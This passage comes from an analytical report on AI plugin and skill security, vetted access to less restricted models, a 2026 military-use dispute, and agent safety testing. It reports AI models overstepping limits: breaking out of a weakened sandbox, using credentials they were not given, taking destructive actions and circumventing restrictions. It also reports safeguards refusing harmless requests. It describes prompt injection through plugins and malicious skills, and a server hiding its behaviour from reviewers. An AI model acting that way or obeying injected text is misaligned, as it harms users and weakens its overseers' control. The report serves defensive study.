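| The imitation of Paperclip on skills.sh | Identity check | A criminal with a false or borrowed identity |
| ClawHavoc's malicious installation steps | Scan of the skill | Steps that resemble ordinary setup |
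| AIR's imitation documentation page | A reviewer who checks who owns the page | Changes to the page after approval |
| An attacker's takeover of an author's account | None | Anything that the scans do not recognise |

Identity checks are most effective against attackers who need many disposable accounts, but they do little when an attacker has taken over an honest company's systems, because the attacker then operates under the company's verified name. The domain check has a narrower gap, since a plugin that contains only skills has no server to connect and its author never has to complete the check.

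Direct uploads probably help with the flaw behind Plugin4Shell. OpenAI receives the files it reviews, so an attacker who later took over the author's code repository could not use it to change them. This protects skills but not the server.

Larkspur could change what its server does without changing the name, description, inputs or labels of its tool for finding a free hour. When the model sends a date, the server returns "Thursday, 3 pm". The server could also copy the user's appointments to an advertiser, or add a sentence to its answer that tells the model to search the user's email. It could even hide this behaviour from the reviewers, because Larkspur created their test account and can recognise it.

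A daily scan of tool definitions would miss all three. If OpenAI also called the tool each day, it might notice the added sentence, but it could not detect the copying of appointments, which happens entirely on Larkspur's computers. Larkspur's verified identity would make it easier to hold the company responsible afterwards, and OpenAI reserves the right to remove a plugin that breaks the rules.

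### What administrators control

An organisation can limit the damage from a dishonest plugin by restricting who uses it and what data it receives. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate settings for installing a plugin and for using the apps inside it, so an employee may have Larkspur's plugin but no access to its calendar connection.

New plugins and apps are generally off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, where administrators can grant access by role. In ChatGPT Business, apps are on by default, and administrators can only switch them on or off for everyone.

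Administrators can also allow an app to read but not write, where the app supports this. When an app later adds tools, they can enable all of them, only those that read, or none. Enabling none suits cautious organisations because it stops new tools that have passed OpenAI's automated checks from reaching staff unnoticed. Another setting determines when ChatGPT must ask the user before acting, ranging from every action to only the riskier ones.

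Role settings do not fully restrict access to plugins made only of skills. Once an administrator enables such a plugin for the workspace, other eligible members can use it even if their role shows it as disabled. A company therefore cannot rely on role settings to limit a skill to its finance department.

Under "Manage domains", an administrator chooses which email domains staff may use when they connect an account to an app. Larkspur's customers might allow only their own company's addresses, so that nobody connects a personal calendar. An empty list allows every domain. Other controls treat empty lists differently. With custom GPTs, an empty list of web domains blocked every action, and in the current Google Drive controls, an empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive. An administrator who assumes that an empty list always blocks everything would leave account connections open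 to any domain.

A different restriction stops employees from linking company accounts to their personal ChatGPT workspaces. Enterprise customers must ask OpenAI's support staff to switch it on. It covers only certain apps and does not disconnect accounts that employees have already linked.

Administrators can also allow software that has not passed the directory's review. OpenAI does not verify custom apps, and advises organisations to add only those they know and trust. Some public plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which stands for quality, reliability and usefulness, but OpenAI tells organisations that the badge does not replace their own security review.

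#### Workspace agents

One employee builds a workspace agent and others share it. These agents can run on a schedule or answer questions in Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that administrators can set separate permissions for running agents, building them, publishing them, and publishing ones that use a shared account.

Shared accounts need the most care. If a manager publishes an agent connected to their own email account, colleagues who use the agent may be able to read the manager's mail or send messages in the manager's name. In Slack, every app connection must be shared because the agent cannot pause for each person to sign in. OpenAI recommends creating a separate account for the agent, with only the access it needs.

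Agents ask for approval before write actions by default, but the builder can change this to "never ask" for some apps. Builders can also add constraints, such as allowing email only to company addresses. They describe the constraint in ordinary language, and OpenAI's software turns it into a rule for them to check. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), administrators can set such constraints for the whole workspace.

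A limit on recipients could stop an agent from emailing stolen data to a stranger, even after a successful prompt injection. It would not stop the injection, because constraints apply to the agent's requests and not to the results. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", but a permitted search can still return an email that contains the word.

Enterprise and Edu customers can export logs of agents' runs and tool calls, nearly always within 30 minutes of the event. This lets them investigate a leak the same day, but the logs usually arrive too late to stop it.

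### How Anthropic and DeepSeek compare

Anthropic relies less than OpenAI on human review before listing. It scans a submitted MCP server automatically and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic later selects the server for "Verified" status, which it reserves for listings that seem especially useful. Anthropic states that even verification is not a security audit. OpenAI's procedure is stronger before listing because developers must submit test cases with a server before its first publication.

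Some of Anthropic's written rules are stricter than OpenAI's. Its Software Directory Policy prohibits extensions that direct Claude to fetch instructions about its behaviour from outside sources. AIR's landing-page skill depended on this technique, and OpenAI's guidelines have no equally direct ban. Anthropic also requires authors to verify that they own or control the addresses their software connects to, except for plugins that use connectors already in the directory. It rejects any tool that combines reading with writing, so that a user can permit one without the other.

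The rules help only if someone checks that developers follow them. Anthropic has said that missing labels are the most common reason it rejects or delays MCP submissions, accounting for 30% of rejections. A program can detect a missing label instantly, but checking whether a label is true requires working out what the tool actually does.

Red Hat found that plugins for Claude Code had no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandboxing. This criticism seems too harsh for Anthropic's own community marketplace, which screens plugins automatically, but it is a fair warning about third-party marketplaces.

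The Chinese developer DeepSeek has a large plugin system but had not opened an official store as of early November. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) reports that Harness, DeepSeek's agent software, had about 35,000 third-party plugins, and that roughly 60% of active users had made or installed one. DeepSeek promised a marketplace and better plugin security. Neither TechNode nor 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) mentions terms for reviewing plugins, so it is too early to compare review standards.

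For now, DeepSeek leaves users to judge whether plugins are safe. Its *Safe Use Policy* advises them to install only plugins that come from trusted sources and "have been reviewed", without naming a reviewer. It also recommends running Harness in a separate virtual machine or container with few privileges. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) examined about 11,000 plugins in September and found almost no official system for governing them (*我们拆了 1.1 万个 DeepSeek Harness 插件，发现官方几乎没有建立插件治理机制*). It also warned that installing a plugin could expose a user's API key.

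Harness will be harder to review than a calendar connection. DeepSeek advertises that "everything is a plugin", including the models, the storage and the sandboxes. A reviewer would have to consider whether a plugin could replace the component meant to contain it.

### Declarations that an agent would enforce

Researchers have proposed a more direct control, in which an extension declares what it needs and the agent blocks everything else. Iqbal and colleagues recommended something similar for the 2023 plugins, and Liu, Wang and colleagues have called for capability-based permission systems for skills.

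The "capabilities" field in OpenAI's plugin manifest is part of the plugin's listing. Larkspur could write "Find free time" there, and users would see that description. OpenAI does not present the field as a limit on what the plugin can access.

A binding declaration would work differently. Let D be the set of actions that an extension declares and P the set that the user and administrator permit. The agent would carry out an action x for the extension only if

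x ∈ D ∩ P

meaning that x is in both sets. If Larkspur declared only access to its own calendar, the agent would refuse to search the user's mail on the plugin's behalf, whatever its skill said. This would close the consent gap that Li and colleagues describe.

The hard part is knowing whom the agent is acting for. A user might ask the agent to find a free hour and email it to Anna. Nothing in the model's call to the email tool reliably shows whether the user or the plugin prompted it. If the agent applied Larkspur's limits to the whole conversation, it would refuse this ordinary request. If it allowed whatever any installed extension had declared, installing one email plugin would let all the other extensions use email too.

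Enforcement is easier for scripts, because they run as separate programs. A sandbox can limit the calendar skill's script to one folder and one web address, whether or not the script is malicious. It cannot restrict a remote server this way, because the agent controls only what it sends to the server.

Authors also have a reason to declare too much. A plugin that declares access to the whole network will never fail because its author forgot to list an address, and most users will probably approve it. A directory could counter this by rejecting declarations broader than a plugin's purpose requires. Larkspur would then have to explain why a calendar needs the user's mail. If it had a good reason, such as reading invitations, the declaration would be accurate and the agent would enforce it correctly, but Larkspur's server could still misuse every message it received.

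## Less restricted models for vetted customers and governments

Vetted access controls who can use a model with fewer restrictions. Platforms need it because some requests are legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. For example, a security engineer who finds a flaw in their employer's payroll software might ask a model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to check how serious it is. A thief who wants the payroll data could send the same request.

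A model that refuses every request for an exploit stops the engineer from testing the flaw, but one that answers every request gives the exploit to the thief. The right response depends on who sent the request and whether they have permission to test the system, so reading the request more carefully doesn't help much. Specialists call such work dual-use. Biology has the same problem, since some of what a vaccine researcher needs to know could also help someone make a disease more dangerous.

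Anthropic and OpenAI both keep strict safeguards for the general public and relax some of them for customers they have checked.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it to anyone with a paid plan. Organisations that need the restricted abilities for cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

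Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories and flag the risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications automatically pass a flagged request to a weaker model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), so the user often still gets an answer. Businesses that use Anthropic's API have to set up this fallback themselves.

Anthropic has changed which tasks it restricts. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that from version 5.1 onwards, Fable could look for vulnerabilities in software but not write exploits for them. Requests for exploits, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) and searches for flaws in compiled programs still went to Opus models, as did requests for research and development in the life sciences.

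Because the two products share a model, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards gains much of what a Mythos customer has, without applying. The vetting therefore depends on those safeguards. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that generally defeats the safeguards. This is encouraging, but attackers have had much more time since the release.

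The US government has also influenced who gets access. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an export-control directive led to the shutdown of both. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to US organisations.

### Who gets Mythos, and what Anthropic checks

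Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for security work. They cover Mythos and also the newer Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing and writing exploits, with authorisation | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
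| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

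The evidence required for Red Team Access is harder to fake. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been a registered business for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent client reference or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. For Specialized Access, it reviews every application in depth together with the US government.

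Applicants also state that they have certain security controls, which for the two higher levels include background checks and devices managed by the organisation. Anthropic mostly takes their word for this, but its software enforces a few of the rules. For instance, if an organisation exceeds its number of approved users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and only as far as the customer's level allows. A penetration tester with Mythos still faces the biology safeguards. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose at every level.

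By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days, so that automated checks can flag misuse and people can review the flags. Some organisations are exempt. For others, Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer's own staff would do any human review. This protects confidential data, but it would be a poor way to catch misuse that involves the customer's management.

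The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for turning applicants down. Anthropic considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

Biomedical researchers apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Professionals in the programme get safeguards designed for research and development, while all other safeguards stay in place. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, so researchers outside the programme had to use Opus. By then, Anthropic had enrolled only the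 first participants. The November announcement describes both programmes as recently expanded, but doesn't say what a biologist has to prove.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it started with automated identity checks and that OpenAI then added levels for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and offers two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and is open to adults and organisations. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply.

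Anthropic lets even an individual with Defense Access use Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for security work, but restricts what that person can do with it. OpenAI instead limits which models have reduced refusals, reserving them on its newest models for Red customers. Blue customers get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Even Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced of OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models, and can call it only from approved internet addresses.

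For individuals, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes government ID and know-your-customer checks, the kind that banks use. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device for signing in, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. Members who turn this protection off can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

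After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. On the newer models, the user must also select it for each request, or the standard safeguards apply. These steps make an approved company less likely to use a less restricted model by accident, for example in a public chatbot. OpenAI prohibits customers from using Daybreak in products for outsiders and runs a separate partner programme for that purpose.

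OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as additional to OpenAI's other safeguards.

### Using the model without talking to it

A customer may need only the result of the model's work. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards something harmful. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never write prompts for Mythos, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

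Anthropic applies the same reasoning to security companies. These companies can apply to use Mythos for clients if their own staff operate it and review what the client receives. They can also apply to sell defensive products in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

These limits remove the most flexible form of misuse, but an attacker who scans somebody else's code can still use the resulting list of flaws. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, so preventing this misuse depends largely on how well Anthropic can check ownership, especially for open-source software that anyone can copy.

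### Evidence of benefits, wrongful refusals and misuse

Project Glasswing, an April 2026 programme, gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos. Anthropic says this let defenders repair flaws before attackers had similar models. The claim is plausible, but the August announcement does not include the number of flaws found or repaired.

There is better evidence that the public safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both are the same model, so much of the five-point gap probably comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, though some of it may be chance. The effect varies with the type of work, and on a test of scientific research the 5.2 versions scored less than a point apart.

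Some of the blocked requests are harmless. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April to identify interesting patterns in some new Git configuration options and being refused on cybersecurity grounds.

Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1. It also reported that the biology safeguards intervened 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than they had when Fable 5 launched. Part of the cybersecurity reduction came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't show that the classifiers became that much more accurate. Neither percentage measures how many harmless requests the safeguards still block. Vetted customers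 of both companies can still have permitted work blocked.

In the clearest admission of a screening failure, OpenAI said it had found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised but did not say how many accounts the fault affected, or whether anyone had used one to do harm. Neither company reports on its programme pages how often vetted customers have misused or leaked their access, the figure outsiders would most need to judge these programmes.

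### How many bad applicants get through

A simple calculation shows what screening can achieve. Let N be the number of applicants, b the share who intend harm, m the chance that the screening misses such a person, and r the chance that it rejects an honest one. Then

bad applicants admitted = N × b × m

honest applicants refused = N × (1 − b) × r

The table assumes 10,000 applicants and an r of 5%. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

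| Share with bad intentions (b) | Share of these missed (m) | Bad applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused | Bad applicants among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 495 | About 1 in 1,900 |
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 495 | About 1 in 470 |
| 10% | 5% | 50 | 450 | 1 in 172 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 450 | About 1 in 44 |

A programme could become less safe as it attracts more criminals, even if its checks don't get worse, because the same screening admits ten times as many bad actors if ten times as many apply. Stricter checks would lower m but usually raise r, and in every row the programme already refuses more honest people than it admits bad actors.

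Anthropic also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If a bad applicant had an independent 5% chance of approval each time, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, because an applicant with no registered business will fail for the same reason each time, and one who learns what was missing may do better on the next attempt.

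Screening also doesn't stop thieves from taking over honest customers' accounts. In the first row, Anthropic or OpenAI would admit 9,405 honest applicants. If thieves took over one in a thousand of those accounts each year, they would gain about nine, nearly twice the five that bad applicants obtained by applying. This risk is a good reason for OpenAI's physical keys and for Anthropic's rule that, from 15 December 2026, even Defense Access customers must use phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

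The risk also depends on how much harm each bad actor could do. Five people with a tool for analysing malware may do little damage, whereas one person with real help towards a biological weapon could do a great deal. It therefore makes sense to tolerate a higher m for Defense Access than for biology or for attacks on power grids.

### The 2026 dispute over military use

Governments are unusual customers because they are easy to identify, so the issue is how they may use the model. In 2026 this issue led to a legal fight between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

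According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

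In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

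Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

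Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 6 March Hegseth's department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

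#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, the district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a back door, but it backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. That left its claim that it could not trust the company. The court noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic, saying "we are very close here", even though the government portrayed the company as a potential saboteur.

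On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It upheld the department's decision by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough for the decision, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

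Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the September ruling supports the limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, but did not revive the separate designation that the San Francisco court had found unlawful. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

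Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government have been less hostile than the lawsuits suggest. The district court noted in August that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, and the government now helps decide who gets Specialized Access.

### What survives on a closed network

A provider can limit how a customer uses a model by contract, by technical safeguards, or by monitoring use and withdrawing access after misuse. On Anthropic's ordinary service, these methods reinforce one another because the company runs the model and can see requests that its safeguards flag. When a government runs the model inside its own secure systems, Anthropic loses most of that visibility and control.

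| Limit | Ordinary commercial service | Closed government network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Apply, and monitoring can reveal a breach | Apply, but the provider may never learn of a breach |
| Refusals learned in training | Apply | Apply, unless someone retrains the model |
| Classifiers that block requests | Apply | Apply only if the customer runs them |
| Monitoring by the provider | Possible | Lost, unless the customer shares its records |
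| Withdrawal of access | Immediate | The provider can withhold new versions but not recall the installed one |

According to the court record, few safeguards remained in Claude Gov. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The ban on two uses was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also could not directly see what the department did with Claude or access the model after deployment.

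Training is the most durable of these limits because it is part of the model's weights and needs no connection to the provider. It is also imprecise, since a model that receives a batch of phone records often can't tell whether they belong to Americans or whether a court has approved the search. Refusals designed for the public can also obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

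OpenAI has its own agreement for classified use, to which the same distinctions apply. A promise about surveillance or weapons is more reliable if OpenAI operates the model itself and can see how the department uses it. If the department runs the model alone, OpenAI has to rely on the model's training, the contract and the department's good faith.

### Who should decide what is lawful and wise

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public, not Anthropic's unelected managers, must decide how the country fights. The institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case, argues that a supplier creates a risk for the armed forces if it can withhold or change an important technology or attach conditions to it, even if it has no wish to sabotage them. It adds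 that commanders can't plan around a different list of forbidden uses for every piece of software.

This argument is partly weakened by the fact that Anthropic could not have switched Claude off on a closed network during an operation, or even known about the operation. But it could still train later versions to behave differently, so the institute's worry about a supplier changing its product has some substance. The department could reduce that risk by testing each new version before installing it, which it would need to do with any company's model.

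One argument for provider limits is that a model can perform a lawful task badly, and its developer may know more about its failures than the customer does. Anthropic told the department that its proposals came from its understanding of how the models behave and were not a judgement on military operations. This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, because part of that dispute was about reliability, which testing could in principle settle. It is weaker for surveillance, because Anthropic would still object, perhaps more strongly, if Claude worked perfectly. There the company was asking for more protection than the law provides, and the usual remedy in a democracy is to change the law. But legislatures are slow, and in the meantime a private company is normally free to decline work it considers wrong.

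Both sides could have kept their principles by no longer doing business with each other. The department can choose another supplier, as the San Francisco court accepted, and Anthropic can refuse to sell. The government went much further and tried to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. A desire for control over military decisions does not explain that step, because a contractor's unrelated use of Claude gives Anthropic no influence over those decisions.

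The effect of such limits also depends on other suppliers. If a rival accepts "all lawful uses", Anthropic's refusal keeps its own model out of surveillance but may not prevent the surveillance. If every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, the limits would be far more effective, but a few private companies would then be setting military policy, and the argument for democratic control would be much harder to answer.

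## Tests with live tools and the incidents of 2026

A developer has to know what its model can do before it can decide which customers need vetting. A model's abilities depend partly on its tools, so developers and government institutes test models with working tools. In 2026 several of these tests went wrong, and models told to attack fictional companies broke into real ones.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

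Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for additions such as a web browser. They called it compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would improve the model by the same amount as the addition. If a model with a browser answers questions as well as a model trained with five times the compute and no browser, the browser's gain is fivefold. Davidson and colleagues surveyed tools, scaffolding and other additions, and estimated gains of more than fivefold for most and more than twentyfold for some.

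Those estimates are based on 2023 models and benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to current agents. But the reasoning still holds. A developer that tests a model alone and then releases it with a browser is releasing a more capable system than the one it tested.

Tools also change how safely a model behaves. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 141 tasks that used skills. In 91 tasks, an ordinary request such as editing a document came with a malicious skill. Ten of these skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. The remaining 50 tasks used harmless skills, to check whether an agent simply refused everything. All tasks ran in a sandbox with fake credentials, and the researchers decided in advance what counted as a successful attack.

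The researchers ran several models twice, first with a minimal set of tools and then inside a full agent product. The table shows the outcomes of the 91 malicious tasks.

| Model and setting | Attack succeeded | Model blocked or refused it | Attack not reached or no sign of it | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
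| GPT-5.3 Codex, minimal tools | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku, minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku in Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who tested GPT-5.4-mini only with minimal tools would have underestimated the danger of using it in Codex by about a third. The underestimate for Haiku is larger but less reliable, because most of its runs with minimal tools were inconclusive.

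For Sonnet, successful attacks and refusals were both nearly twice as common in Claude Code as with minimal tools. Among runs that ended in one or the other, the attack succeeded 37% of the time in Claude Code and 36% with minimal tools. Claude Code therefore seems to have brought more runs to the dangerous step without making Sonnet more likely to refuse once there. With minimal tools, many runs had ended harmlessly for reasons unrelated to caution.

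The user's own settings made a smaller difference. When the researchers gave Claude Code the notes and memory of an imaginary solo developer, Sonnet's refusals fell from 56 to 52, but successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31.

The agents were best at spotting hidden text and obvious injected instructions. They did worst when the harmful step looked like normal configuration or packaging work. Many of the malicious skills found on marketplaces likewise presented malware as an ordinary part of installation.

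Zhuang and colleagues also scanned the same skills without running them. The best existing scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious skills. VirusTotal flagged none, which is less surprising given that most of the attacks were new. The researchers' own scanner, a language model with a prompt based on known attacks on agents, flagged 80 and wrongly flagged two of the 50 harmless skills. The same team wrote the prompt and most of the attacks, so the scanner may do worse against other people's attacks.

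### Testing what a model can do with tools

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a protected piece of data, the "flag", on another machine. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model must complete many steps in a row in a simulated network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI found that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was somewhat better than earlier ones at capture-the-flag challenges and much better at multi-step attacks.

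A month later AISI tested a newer version. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but that matters little here because one success shows that the model has the ability.

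AISI deliberately makes its tests permissive. It switches off some of the developer's safeguards and, until the summer of 2026, gave models open internet access in its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. The results therefore show roughly what a model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to restrict it.

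### Testing resistance to injected instructions

To test resistance to prompt injection, researchers put a hostile instruction in something the agent will read and count how often the agent carries it out. *MCPTox*, for example, put its instructions in tool descriptions. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of skills, in which none of the 27 attempts against three Claude models succeeded.

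A score of zero is reassuring only if the test was large. No successes in 27 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. Even the 720 failed attempts in the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4%.

Small success rates matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of working at least once in 100 tries, and one that works 0.4% of the time will almost certainly work at least once in 1,000 tries. Against an assistant that reads incoming mail, each try may require only an email.

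Real attempts are not independent, just as repeated applications for vetted access are not. An attacker who repeats the same message may fail every time, but one who changes it may do better, as Rehberger did against Claude Code. A test report is more useful if it gives both the success rate per attempt and the success rate after many attempts by an attacker who adapts.

### Testing whether a model stays within its permissions

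A model can also exceed its permissions when nobody is attacking it. Developers test for this by giving an agent a task that is easier to finish by breaking a rule, such as using a password it happens to find, and checking whether it does.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

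Earlier results also show improvement from one model to the next. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a second-hand summary of the safety report on Mythos Preview, describes tests for destructive actions in Claude Code, such as deleting things the user wanted to keep. Mythos Preview took such actions in 18% to 25% of the tests, and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%. Both rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, which can steer the rest.

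The same summary reports that Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview and found it circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At that rate, a service that produced ten million responses could still have up to 1,000 such cases without any attacker.

### Skills that are safe alone but risky together

Most reviews assess one extension at a time, but an agent can use everything its user has installed. To measure how much these reviews miss, Wang and colleagues scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub for eight capabilities, such as using passwords, and listed ten combinations they considered dangerous, such as reading files and sending data over the internet.

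Of the 1,520 skills, 651 had none of the ten combinations on their own. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) had at least one dangerous combination.

The scanner was crude, however, and sometimes counted a skill as using passwords because its description mentioned them. A person checked a sample of 200 flagged combinations with help from two language models and found that only about 18% were real risks, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 27%. On the researchers' assumptions, about 4% of all pairs were therefore risky.

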